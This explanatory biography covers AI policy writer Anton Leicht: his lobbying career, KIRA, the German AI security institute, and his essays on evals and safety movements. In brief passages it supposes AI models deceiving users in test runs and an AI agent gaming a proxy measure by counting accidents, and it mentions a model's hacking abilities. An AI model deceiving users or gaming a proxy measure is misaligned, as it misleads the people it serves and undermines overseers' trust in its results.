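# Anton Leicht: from German politics to AI policy writing and the Carnegie Endowment

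## Education and first jobs in German politics

Anton Leicht is a German writer and researcher on the politics of artificial intelligence. He is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and writes the Substack newsletter *Threading the Needle*. According to his Carnegie staff biography, *Anton Leicht*, he studies the political economy of AI, meaning who gains, loses and holds power as AI spreads, and how this shapes policy. He moved from philosophy to this subject through work in parliament and at a Berlin lobbying consultancy.

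Leicht's field, AI policy, covers the laws, spending and diplomacy by which governments respond to AI, and the work of advising on them. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese, partly because the work takes so much compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. AI middle powers are countries, such as Germany, Japan and Canada, that have economic or diplomatic weight but do not build frontier models. AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Their proposals often rely on evals, which are tests of what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave.

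There is little information about Leicht's education and career before he worked on AI. He writes in one sentence on his personal website that he trained in philosophy and then held several jobs in economic and technology policy in Germany and at EU level. Two short institutional biographies add a degree and a few details about the kinds of work he did. The few known dates come from a debating magazine and the German lobby register.

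### Training in philosophy

Leicht holds an MSc in Philosophy and Public Policy from the London School of Economics, according to the Carnegie Endowment and MINT Research's *Anton Leicht*, a profile from his time as a doctoral student. Neither source gives a thesis topic or an earlier degree. The MINT profile also lists an interest in moral philosophy and decision theory.

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. Usually the uncertainty is about facts: will it rain, will the drug work. Normative uncertainty is different, because it can remain after all the facts are in. A person may know exactly what each option would bring about and still not know which moral view is the right one to judge it by. ("Moral uncertainty" is the narrower term. Normative uncertainty can also cover doubt about other standards, such as what counts as a rational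 choice.)

An invented example, not one of Leicht's models, shows why this is hard. Suppose an official has money for one of two health programmes. Programme A would save ten lives in a city, and Programme B would save six in a poor, remote district. On one moral view, every life counts the same and nothing else matters, so A scores 10 and B scores 6. On a rival view, helping the worst off counts for much more, so A scores 2 and B scores 12. The official thinks the first view is 60% likely to be right and the rival view 40%.

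She could simply follow the view she finds most likely, and fund A. But that ignores how much the rival view says is at stake. So she might instead weight each score by her confidence in the view behind it, just as a gambler weights each payout by its odds:

- Programme A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8
- Programme B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.4

Now B wins, even though she thinks the view that favours it is probably wrong.

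The trouble is that neither view determines how its points compare with the other's. Halving the rival view's scores, to 1 and 6, leaves its own ranking unchanged but makes the totals 6.4 for A and 6.0 for B, which flips the decision. The method also gives extreme views a great deal of influence. If the official had even 1% confidence in a third view that scored B at 1,000 and A at zero, that view would add ten points to B's total and settle the decision almost by itself.

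A democratic approach has an obvious attraction, at least for public decisions. The official is spending other people's money, and it isn't clear why her private split of 60 to 40 should decide anything. She could put the choice to a vote. If 55 citizens in 100 prefer B, then B wins, and nobody has to find an exchange rate between moral views, because voters only state which option they prefer. But a simple vote ignores how strongly people hold their views, so 55 mild preferences beat 45 desperate ones. Someone must also decide who gets to vote, which is itself a moral question on which people disagree. One could reasonably think that the approach moves the original problem without solving it.

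MINT Research also lists social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one choice, among Leicht's interests. It is closely related to his doctorate, which is about who should have a say in the choices of AI agents.

### Competitive debating

Leicht also debated competitively at a fairly high level. *Tübingen wins Tilbury House Cologne Open* (Leicht, 2019), his June 2019 report for the debating magazine *Achte Minute*, lists him as a finalist. He and Luise Häder, speaking for a joint Heidelberg and Münster team, had to defend a motion opposing artworks that humanise Germans who supported the Nazi regime during the Second World War. They lost to a pair from Tübingen.

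The final followed the usual format of international student debating, in which two teams of two argue for the motion and two against, on sides they do not choose. Leicht and Häder were the "closing government" team, which must support the motion without contradicting the other team on its side, yet add enough new argument to beat that team as well. This is decent training for making a case on behalf of a politician or a client. The report is one of the few dated records of his early years. The order of the names in it suggests that Häder spoke for Heidelberg and Leicht for Münster, though that alone does not show where he studied.

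### Work in parliament

The Carnegie Endowment says Leicht previously worked in "parliament, government and public affairs" in Germany and the EU, but does not say which parliament or what his job there was. In the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, advisers do much of the policy work. They work either for a single member or for a parliamentary group, which consists of all the members from one party or from allied parties. A group's adviser usually covers one field for all of the group's members, while a member's adviser covers whatever that member needs at the time. Members sit on specialised committees, though, and their staff tend to specialise with them.

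Much of the work is reading and drafting. When a ministry sends a bill to parliament, the adviser works out what it would change, who has complained about it and where the member's party stands. She writes the briefing for the committee session, and perhaps an amendment, a speech or written questions that the government has to answer. She also meets the companies, associations and campaign groups that want the bill changed. Hardly any of this appears under the adviser's name, so the work is difficult to trace afterwards.

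These jobs are a common way into politics. One member of the Bundestag has held nearly all of them, according to the official biography on the Bundestag's website. That member was a student assistant to another member from 2011 to 2016, then a research associate in the same office for a few months, and later head of office for two other members in turn.

It is not clear whether Leicht followed any part of this career path. His website and the two biographies don't give dates for his time in parliament or name a member or group he worked for. The safest description of his subjects is his website's phrase "economic and technology policy", although it covers all his work in German and EU politics, not just his time in parliament. It is also unclear what "government" refers to in the Carnegie biography, since none of the three accounts names a post in a ministry or another part of the executive.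 The word may be a loose description of his work in parliament, or it may refer to a separate job.

### Berlin Global Advisors

One early employer is much easier to document because it appears in Germany's public lobby register. The Lobby Register Act, as published by the legal database juris, defines lobbyists as people or organisations that try to influence decisions of parliament or the federal government, or pay others to do so. They must register if they lobby regularly or as a business on behalf of others. Berlin Global Advisors, a Berlin consultancy, first registered in February 2022.

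The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), the firm's entry for the spring and summer of 2023, lists Anton Leicht among nine employees who lobbied directly. The firm reported that between 21 and 30 people worked in lobbying overall, so it counted him among the minority who represented clients' interests in person rather than in a supporting role.

The firm called itself an independent strategic consultancy for political institutions, companies and investors. It claimed more than 50 partners and advisers, with offices in Berlin, Düsseldorf, Frankfurt, Hamburg, Brussels, London and New York, and it put its spending on lobbying in 2022 at just under 750,000 euros. The entry names seven clients:

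| Client | Business |
|---|---|
| Metrc | Software for tracking legal cannabis |
| U.S. Industrial Pellet Association | American wood pellet industry |
| Global Blue Deutschland | Tax refunds for shoppers from abroad |
| Planet Payment Germany | Payment services |
| Urenco Deutschland | Uranium enrichment |
| McPhy Energy | Equipment for making hydrogen |
| Illumina | Gene sequencing |

No AI developer is among them. The firm also ticked 51 fields of interest, from food safety and shipping to defence. Several are close to Leicht's later subjects, including cybersecurity, data protection, digitalisation, industrial policy, and science and technology. But the entry does not assign clients or fields to individual employees, so it does not show what he worked on. He may have done the EU work mentioned in his biographies at this firm, since it had a Brussels office and listed EU legislation among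 its fields, though that is a guess.

A government affairs firm sells its clients roughly what a Bundestag adviser knows about lawmaking. When a company learns that a new law may affect it, the firm finds out which ministry is drafting the bill and which members will handle it, helps the company put its position in terms those people can use, and arranges for them to hear it. Some clients only want to know what legislation is coming.

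A later entry by the same firm, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists individual contracts. These date from after Leicht's time on the list or name other staff, so they illustrate the firm's kind of work rather than his part in it. The American pellet association pays between 150,001 and 200,000 euros for help in informing German politicians about the industrial use of wood energy. A maker of nuclear fuel wants support during a licensing procedure for its plant in Lingen. The economic section of the United Arab Emirates' embassy buys background research and analysis, and a battery recycling foundation wants its view heard as Germany turns an EU regulation on batteries into national law. The Chinese technology company Huawei is also listed, arguing for a "non-discriminatory approach" in German rules on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Similar disputes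 over which country's technology a state should allow into its networks are now common throughout AI policy.

The register also gives the only definite dates for any of Leicht's jobs in German politics. The entry that includes him was valid from 14 April to 18 August 2023. The next available entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), took effect on 16 January 2024. In it, the firm listed ten people who lobbied directly, and Leicht was not one of them. The firm must have removed his name between August 2023 and January 2024.

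The job's exact start and end dates are therefore uncertain. He may have joined the firm well before April 2023, and an employee who stops lobbying can drop off the list without leaving the firm. The dates also don't show whether he worked in parliament first. The Carnegie Endowment mentions parliament before public affairs, which would be the more usual order for such a career, since firms like to hire people who know how a member's office works.

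## The move into AI policy: the KIRA Center and a doctorate

Leicht was a research associate for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022, the KIRA Center reported in Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2025). He appeared on the consultancy's list of lobbyists a few months later. He then joined KIRA, a small Berlin think tank.

He then came to AI through policy work at KIRA and, at the same time, a doctorate at the University of Bayreuth. His doctorate was on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

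Neither his work at KIRA nor his doctorate has a published start date. The first firm date for both is 2 August 2024, when the online magazine Tech Policy Press published *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) with an author note that mentions them. He had probably turned to AI some months before. An older version of his website lists, without dates, pieces on the economics of regulating foundation models in Europe, on how AI companies govern themselves, and on the near future of AI. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other products build.) The first two subjects were in the news in November 2023, when EU negotiators were fighting over foundation models and OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive. If he wrote the pieces then, he was moving into AI at about the time the consultancy stopped listing him.

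### The KIRA Center

KIRA is the German abbreviation for "Centre for AI Risks and Impacts". Daniel Privitera is its founder and executive director. According to AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*, he is also a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report and helped chair the group that drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He was already active in the European debate in November 2023, when he argued in an interview, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models.

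The centre first registered as a lobbying organisation on 2 January 2024. Its earliest campaign concerned the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which began as a law about narrow systems such as driving assistants. KIRA wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI too, and to require providers of such models to evaluate them and disclose information. After EU negotiators agreed on a text with such requirements in December 2023, KIRA pressed the German government to vote for it.

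Leicht described his job there as strategy, research and political outreach on AI policy in Germany and the EU. The outreach resembled his work at the consultancy, except that KIRA has no clients and lobbies only for its own positions. KIRA is also much smaller. In 2024 it received between 140,001 and 150,000 euros in donations and had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff working on lobbying. In 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026), donations rose to between 170,001 and 180,000 euros, roughly two thirds of it from the GTR Foundation.

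In December 2025 KIRA still named only Leicht and Privitera as its lobbyists, and Leicht was still listed in June 2026. The listing is weak evidence that he still worked there, since he had a post at the Carnegie Endowment by then and organisations can be slow to update their entries.

### The argument for state capacity

The Tech Policy Press article contains the idea behind both op-eds Leicht later wrote for KIRA. He argued that AI progress might stall for one of two reasons. Investors might lose patience, because frontier models cost more and more to build and had not yet made much profit. Or the approach behind large language models might prove unsuited to tasks that need more independent action, and researchers would lose time switching to another. He expected any plateau to be temporary.

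He worried about the effect on politics. During a plateau, politicians relax and stop trusting the people who warned them about fast-growing risks. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper, and the supply of energy and trained staff keeps growing. Once progress resumes, it may be very fast, because developers can draw on all of this at once. If language models had first appeared when compute was 100 times more cost-efficient, he argued, governments would have had far less time to respond. Wider adoption would make this worse. The flaws of early chatbots did little harm because hardly anyone depended on them, but a new generation of AI would arrive in workplaces already set up to use it.

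He concluded that people who advise on AI policy should hedge their predictions, and that governments should build the expertise, access and tools to follow the technology themselves, because rules written around one forecast may not fit what happens.

Progress has not plateaued in the two years since. This counts against the scenario but not really against the advice, which he gave because it would help whether progress was fast or slow. But capacity takes years to build, so if progress is fast, a government that waits for its own experts before making binding rules may well be too late.

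### Two op-eds on German AI expertise

In October 2024, Privitera and Leicht argued in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (Privitera and Leicht, 2024) that the country was responding to AI with far too little determination. They saw this as urgent because AI had grown from a niche topic into a central part of economic and security policy, and because Germany would soon have to implement the AI Act. They wrote that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities, hiring top technical staff and convening committees of experts from industry and science.

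A government can bundle AI expertise without founding a separate authority. France's AI institute combines four existing organisations and is not a legal entity of its own, according to Wählisch (2026) in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. A similar arrangement could address the objection that Germany already has a good deal of AI expertise, which it spreads out deliberately, and that a new central body might only duplicate existing ones. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany has a long tradition of distributing federal institutions across the country.

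Leicht wrote the second, much more specific op-ed with Philip Fox, a KIRA colleague who also has a philosophy background. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) called on the incoming German government to found an AI security institute as soon as possible. They wanted the institute to have at most three tasks: to spot new trends in AI early, to advise the government on AI and national security, and to do technical research on threats that AI makes possible. It would not regulate anyone or study the effects of AI on society in general.

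Their main reason was that Germany would otherwise depend on other countries. The United States and China were both betting that AI would soon be central to economic and military power, and Germany was not an essential partner in either country's plans. Without its own experts, it would have to rely on the American and British institutes to share what they learned about dangerous models, and those institutes might put their own national interests first. Even if they did share it, Germany would need someone in government who could judge the information and act on it.

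The model was Britain, which founded the first such institute in 2023 and had over 100 people working there by early 2025. Japan, Canada, India and the United States also had institutes, and France had just announced one. Germany had signed a 2024 declaration recommending that states create them, but it and Italy were the only signatories outside the institutes' international network. Fox and Leicht also credited the British institute with helping make Britain the third power in global AI policy. This claim is harder to accept because Britain also has a large AI industry, and they did not try to separate the two effects.

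They raised and answered two objections. The first was that the EU already has an AI Office. They replied that the office has no mandate for national security and, as a regulator, will find it harder to win the trust that AI companies need to have in an institute before they cooperate on sensitive matters. The second was that the institute would overlap with the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that was due to enforce the AI Act in Germany. They proposed that the agency would supervise the market, while the institute would only research and advise.

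Wählisch raised a harder objection the following year. An institute without powers can discover that a model is dangerous and still be unable to make the company delay its release or improve its safeguards. It also depends on companies for access, so it has a reason not to criticise them too loudly. Fox and Leicht saw the lack of powers as an advantage, because it builds trust. Both points are probably right, and together they create a difficult trade-off. The more readily an institute passes its findings to a regulator, the less companies will want to show it.

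KIRA also used the op-ed for lobbying, sending it on the day of publication, 17 March 2025, to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy. Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2026) records that KIRA declared the proposal a formal lobbying goal nine days later.

### What Germany has done since

Germany's National Security Council decided to found an institute on 8 June 2026, and the government announced its launch in Berlin on 31 August. It is meant to bring together German expertise on what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, according to dpa's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026), which is close to what Privitera and Leicht had asked for. For now it is a "virtual" institution that draws on staff from the Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency. It matches the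 2025 proposal only in part:

| | Fox and Leicht's proposal | The institute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Research and advice only | Research and advice only |
| Subject | Risks to national security | Security and safety of advanced models, with a broader remit planned |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Clearly separate | Supplies part of the core staff |
| Legal form | Company owned by the federal government | No decision yet |
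| Budget | About 60 million euros a year, as in Britain | No long-term plan yet |

The role of the Bundesnetzagentur is the clearest departure. Pralle and colleagues warn that AI companies may withhold confidential information if they fear the agency could use it to seek enforcement against them. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about particular developers.

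The institute's legal form largely determines whom it can hire. A German rule normally forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, and AI companies pay far more. Fox and Leicht therefore pointed to SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which is a state-owned company. Being a company is not enough by itself, because SPRIND can pay more under a special law that lets it make exceptions to the rule. The new institute would need something similar. As of 27 October 2026, the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

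It is hard to say how much the op-eds contributed to the decision. German AI researchers had already called for such an institute in an open letter, which Fox and Leicht mention. Wählisch traces the wider public interest to a later debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the German financial system.

### The doctorate at Bayreuth

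Leicht's doctoral supervisor is the philosopher Johanna Thoma. His project seems to have started with a topic close to that of his master's thesis. On what looks like an early Bayreuth staff page, which lists his room and telephone number as still to be announced, he wrote that he would examine what normative uncertainty means for the design of choices made by artificial agents. He also mentioned working on "emerging technology- and security policy in Berlin", which could refer to either KIRA or the consultancy. Later descriptions focus on democracy. His MINT Research profile lists three questions: who should get a say in what AI agents choose, how to combine those people's views, and what technical and institutional limits apply.

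Suppose a city uses an AI agent to decide which streets to repair first. The first question is whose interests count. Residents pay for the repairs, but commuters from outside the city also use the roads, and so do children, who can't vote. Even a fair-sounding rule, such as including everyone affected, requires somebody to decide who is affected and how strongly.

The second question remains difficult even when everyone agrees on who may vote. Say there are three groups of equal size, which rank three possible rules for the agent as follows:

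| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Busiest streets | Most dangerous streets | Longest-neglected streets |
| Parents | Most dangerous streets | Longest-neglected streets | Busiest streets |
| Outer districts | Longest-neglected streets | Busiest streets | Most dangerous streets |

Two of the three groups, drivers and the outer districts, prefer "busiest" to "most dangerous". "Most dangerous" beats "longest-neglected" by the same margin, and "longest-neglected" beats "busiest", so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever rule the agent follows, two thirds of the voters would prefer a particular other one.

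Voting in rounds only hides the problem. If the city first puts "busiest" against "most dangerous" and then puts the winner against the remaining rule, "longest-neglected" wins. If it starts with a different pair, a different rule wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. No voting system fully escapes this kind of problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any method that always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one of three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single voter always gets their way.

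The third question is whether the agent would carry out the result. If the city told it to repair the most dangerous streets first and it measured danger by counting accidents, it would neglect a street so frightening that nobody walks there any more. Institutions set limits too, because someone has to run the vote, check the agent's work and have the authority to overrule it. A company that sells the agent may not want to build in such controls.

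Beyond Bayreuth, Leicht was a research affiliate of the MINT lab, which the philosopher Seth Lazar leads at the Australian National University, and worked with a research group at the University of Freiburg on the "adaptive governance" of emerging technologies. Both affiliations suit a project that combines moral philosophy with policy, but there is no public record of what he did in either.

The Carnegie Endowment says he has now submitted his dissertation and describes its subject as democratic oversight of AI agents. The word "oversight" suggests more attention to checking what agents do and less to choosing their goals, though it may just be a plainer description of the same work. There is no public sign yet that he has defended or published the dissertation, both of which German universities normally require before a candidate may use the title of doctor.

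### Reasons for the move

Leicht has explained why he started writing about technology policy, but has said less about why he chose AI. In his Roots of Progress Institute profile, he writes that he was frustrated with the state of technology policy and began to write when he felt he had complained to everyone he knew. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he said that Americans were far quicker than Europeans to engage with a newcomer's ideas. In his view, European politics prefers ideas that have come through the proper channels. This helps explain why he came to write for an American audience, but he noticed the difference only after he had begun writing about AI.

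Leicht seems to have moved into AI policy gradually. According to his older website, AI was already one of his subjects as a master's student, before he had any job in the field. There is little reason to link his departure from parliament in December 2022 to the release of ChatGPT a month earlier, because he went to a consultancy that listed no AI developer among its clients. Most likely, his philosophical interest in AI came first, and KIRA then gave him a way to combine it with what he knew about lobbying.

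## Founding and writing Threading the Needle

Leicht posted essays on his personal website for about a year before he had a newsletter. They ranged from German budget policy to the politics of testing AI models, which he discussed in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* (Leicht, 2024). In January 2025, while working at KIRA, he moved to Substack, a newsletter platform, and began *Threading the Needle*.

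In one of the website's first essays, published in January 2024, Leicht proposed that Germany borrow about 150 billion euros over 15 years, outside the constitutional debt limit, to invest in its economy. Such a fund needed a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, and therefore votes from the conservative opposition, which had no obvious reason to rescue a government in trouble. So Leicht aimed much of the essay at the conservatives. He suggested binding limits on what the money could buy, and pointed out that future governments would face the same tight budgets. In most of his AI essays, he similarly asks who would have to agree to a policy and what would give them a reason to.

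The newsletter has no labelled first issue, but the best available date for its start is 23 January 2025. That is the date of the first piece Leicht seems to have written for Substack, which is about AI middle powers, later a main subject of his work at the Carnegie Endowment. The Substack archive goes back to June 2024, but its oldest entries are essays from the website, three of which Leicht marks as archived.

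In his Roots of Progress profile, Leicht attributes his start to frustration and describes his subject as the politics that arise "when fast progress meets slow institutions".

At first Leicht published about once a week, with eleven pieces in the eleven weeks to 7 April 2025. He listed six in the eleven weeks to 6 February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment called the newsletter weekly when he was a visiting scholar there, but his biography as a fellow does not. In April 2025 he sorted posts by format, into essays, dispatches and bylines. By late summer he was sorting them by subject, into politics, geopolitics and political strategy, and by November he had added "middle powers" to the name of the geopolitics section.

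### Early themes

In a 2024 essay, Leicht and Dominik Hermle argued that people should stop treating leading AI companies as research labs with a conscience. They argued that frontier models cost so much to build that only investors and large technology firms can pay for them, and these funders want a return. A company that put safety ahead of profit would lose its compute to a rival that didn't. Leicht, himself a former lobbyist, and Hermle concluded that these companies' policy teams are lobbyists too, however sincere the people in them may be.

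His essay on SB-1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models, is the first full statement of his worry about political backlash. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Leicht argued that governments elsewhere could now say that if even California found safety law too expensive, they certainly couldn't afford it. Worse, in his view, the fight had united companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics in an organised opposition, so safety advocates could no longer present their proposals as common sense. He also expected trouble for compute thresholds, which apply a law only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, because Newsom had criticised them. That prediction has held up poorly, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that again relies on a compute threshold.

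In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, published on 30 January 2025, Leicht extended the worry to AI policy as a whole. He wrote that the path to very capable AI was far more treacherous politically than most observers thought, and that governments and advocates needed to prepare their coalitions and policies. He thought bad politics would hurt people who want faster progress as much as people who fear it.

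Leicht has been better at identifying interests than at forecasting. In June 2024 he already doubted that investors would stay patient, but so far they have, and the data centres they paid for have become a political issue.

### How he builds an argument: the essay on evals

Leicht begins the eval essay by accepting that evals are needed, since a law that puts duties only on dangerous models requires someone to measure which models are dangerous. He leaves the technical quality of evals to others and asks who pays for them, who gains from the results, and how an opponent of regulation could use those results. He finds four weaknesses.

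The first is a conflict of interest. Many organisations that run evals get their money from the same funders as the policy groups that want governments to require evals, so those groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB-1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evals. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it. He proposes that eval organisations become ordinary businesses without a political mission, and that bodies with no stake in the industry, such as government institutes, hire them and decide what they test.

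This is only half convincing. A business that sells evals gains from a law requiring them at least as obviously as a charity does, as the Gray Swan case suggests. The remedy depends on an independent customer, and that customer needs a budget.

Leicht's second point is that headlines rarely distinguish what a model can do from how often it does it. A model that deceives its users in 50 out of 100 test runs is far more worrying than one that does so in 1, but "AI model deceives users" works as a headline for both. Developers don't mind such headlines much, since evidence of a frightening ability helps them persuade investors that they are close to something big. Evals then start to look like part of the companies' publicity. His remedy is thin. He says that eval organisations are best placed to change what they emphasise, and that the problem will last until rules on evals depend less on what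 developers choose to allow.

He names the third weakness after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. A typical finding has the form "the model does X under condition Y". People who already fear X take this as proof that the model can do it, while others point to Y and object that the researchers told the model to misbehave. Both have a point, and as long as both interpretations are plausible, nobody can agree on a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Leicht wants the results that reach the press to be harder to interpret in both ways. He would report how often a model acts against its users without being pushed to and, for misuse, how much more harm an attacker could do with the model than without it. He admits that this is a political wish list and may not suit the science.

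The last and most original weakness is that worrying eval results become easier to ignore each time nothing follows from them. When he wrote, no country required a model to pass particular evals before release, and companies published worrying results and released the models anyway. If the results show that current models are seriously dangerous, he argues, eval organisations should demand that companies stop. If the results only hint at what later models may do, which is what he believed, the alarm is overdone, and critics will remember it when a real danger comes along. More evals could therefore make things worse. He proposes that every set of results state whether it concerns the present model or the direction of progress, and end in a recommendation, from "don't release this" to "release without limits". Someone other than the testers could make the recommendation. Outsiders could later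 check who had raised false alarms.

Officials turned out to be less numb than Leicht had feared in the essay, but years of inaction led to a different failure, a sudden and lopsided response. In 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed an American administration that had been committed to leaving AI alone, and it intervened. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the administration had overreacted because it had built up no expertise beforehand, and that it had designed its approach around hacking. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair their software before attackers get the model. This does little against a model that can design new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them.

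### The case against an AI safety movement

The newsletter's most disputed essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, appeared on 3 September 2025. In it, Leicht told safety advocates to stop trying to create a popular movement and their funders to keep away from such attempts. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, were about to publish a book for a general audience. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, had drawn national headlines in Britain.

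Leicht starts from the premise that arguments about losing control of AI don't draw large crowds to protests. A movement large enough to matter would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and hold them together with simple demands. That suits some causes, such as the campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand that never changed. AI safety has no such demand, because the useful policy keeps changing with the technology. If a movement had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025. A movement that changes its demands also tends to split, since some members will feel betrayed.

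Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying, but the risk of extinction has no such visible measure. Leicht expects a safety movement without one to drift towards whatever its members feel most strongly about, and he expects populist politicians to encourage that drift.

The Brexit example supports Leicht's argument less than he thinks. He notes that UKIP, which had pushed for the referendum, did badly afterwards. But its former leader, Nigel Farage, won 14% of the vote in 2024 with a new party, Reform UK, that campaigned mainly on immigration. A populist movement can apparently survive a change in its main demand. That doesn't make it a good instrument for careful policy, so the example may weaken his reasoning more than his conclusion.

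He also thinks a failed movement would do damage. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed voters really opposed it. Leicht argues that a senator who doesn't need the votes of 5,000 protesters may still take them as a sign that many more people feel the same way. If a foundation recruited and placed the 5,000, they tell her very little about anyone else. Once such recruitment became public, opponents could dismiss even spontaneous support as fake.

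Expert groups would suffer too. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two apart. In AI safety, the two groups often share funders, and few people know the field well enough to see a difference.

Leicht prefers many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a specific interest, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Narrow groups are harder to take over, and their mistakes don't reflect on AI safety as a whole. But if safety funders pay for them, opponents can call them fake as well.

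### Replies from safety advocates

PauseAI makes the most detailed case for a movement. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians often accept the case for AI safety but still do nothing, because no voters are asking them to act. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

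Da Rui and Fournes take the danger of drift seriously. PauseAI's national chapters may adapt to local conditions but must keep to a charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to the name. PauseAI also avoids general anti-AI groups and refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence. These rules may well keep its own chapters in line, but they can't control what other people who dislike AI demand, which is the larger part of Leicht's worry. Da Rui and Fournes also say that a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a hedged set of policies. This is close to Leicht's own premise, but they think a pause is a good enough demand to last.

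Rules also can't prevent guilt by association. In April 2026 the police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). PauseAI condemned the attack, but coverage of it still mentioned the group.

The best reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), questions whether Leicht's advice is still relevant. It mainly responds to *Press Play To Continue*, a later essay in which he opposed a pause in AI development. *Contra Leicht* argues that an anti-AI movement is forming regardless of what Leicht wants, so people who fear extinction should join it and steer it. It also argues that his worry is oddly specific, since safety advocates would need enough power to make a pause popular but too little to influence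 its terms.

Leicht answered that he strongly agreed about the movement, but he doesn't think safety advocates can steer it precisely enough and fears they will discredit their own cause by trying. One reason he gave in the ChinaTalk interview is that people who fear for their jobs want to keep AI out of workplaces. A law that did this would satisfy them, but companies could still build stronger models for internal use, where he sees some of the worst risks.

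Some evidence counts against him on this point. He had predicted that a populist pause would leave out measures such as export controls. But a commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* noted that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt the construction of data centres would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers, including existential risk. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and Soares had met Sanders in February 2026, though it isn't clear that they influenced the clause. At the least, people who worry about extinction can get their concerns into a populist bill, but keeping them there during negotiations would be much harder.

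### The argument after the 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of November 2026, anyone who wanted to build a movement against AI could start from existing opposition. Protests against data centres had spread across the United States, and the campaigns of Tom Steyer in California and Alex Bores in New York had raised the idea of taxing AI use. The essay's title therefore looks dated, but its warning about taking over other people's anger, or being taken over by it, matters more than it did in 2025.

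The public's priorities still support Leicht's first premise. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First draws the opposite conclusion from the same political situation. He argues that Congress will act on AI one way or another and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up, so if safety advocates stay away, lawmakers will leave their concerns out.

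The dispute is about what ends up in the law, so elections can't settle it. Before the vote, Leicht told ChinaTalk that the midterms might stay fairly quiet on AI, since many politicians didn't yet know which way opinion was moving. He expected them to study the results and then feel bound to act in 2027. If the new Congress, which meets in January, limits data centres and AI at work but ignores what companies build internally, he will have been largely right. A law that also dealt with the most dangerous models would support the view of the people who wanted to steer.

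### Finding readers in America

Judging by likes, the newsletter had few readers at first. In April 2025 his Substack essays had between 5 and 24 likes each. But some of the people who noticed them had audiences of their own. On 9 April, eleven weeks after the first Substack essay, the American economics writer James Pethokoukis published an interview with him. Pethokoukis (2025), in *The political economy of AI*, quoted the takeoff essay and asked how to keep AI out of party politics. Leicht answered much as a lobbyist would, by appealing to each side's self-interest. He advised Republicans to prevent visible harm while they governed, Democrats not to punish the technology industry for siding with their opponents, and AI companies to keep some distance from both parties.

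AI safety advocates were reading him too. In February 2025 he wrote that their 2023 strategy was obsolete, which prompted a response on the forum LessWrong, *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*. One self-described outsider on the forum welcomed reframing the subject, while another participant insisted that staying alive was still the point, however unfashionable it sounded. Later that year, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) used the movement essay to represent the sceptics, and by spring 2026 Transformer was calling him a prominent commentator.

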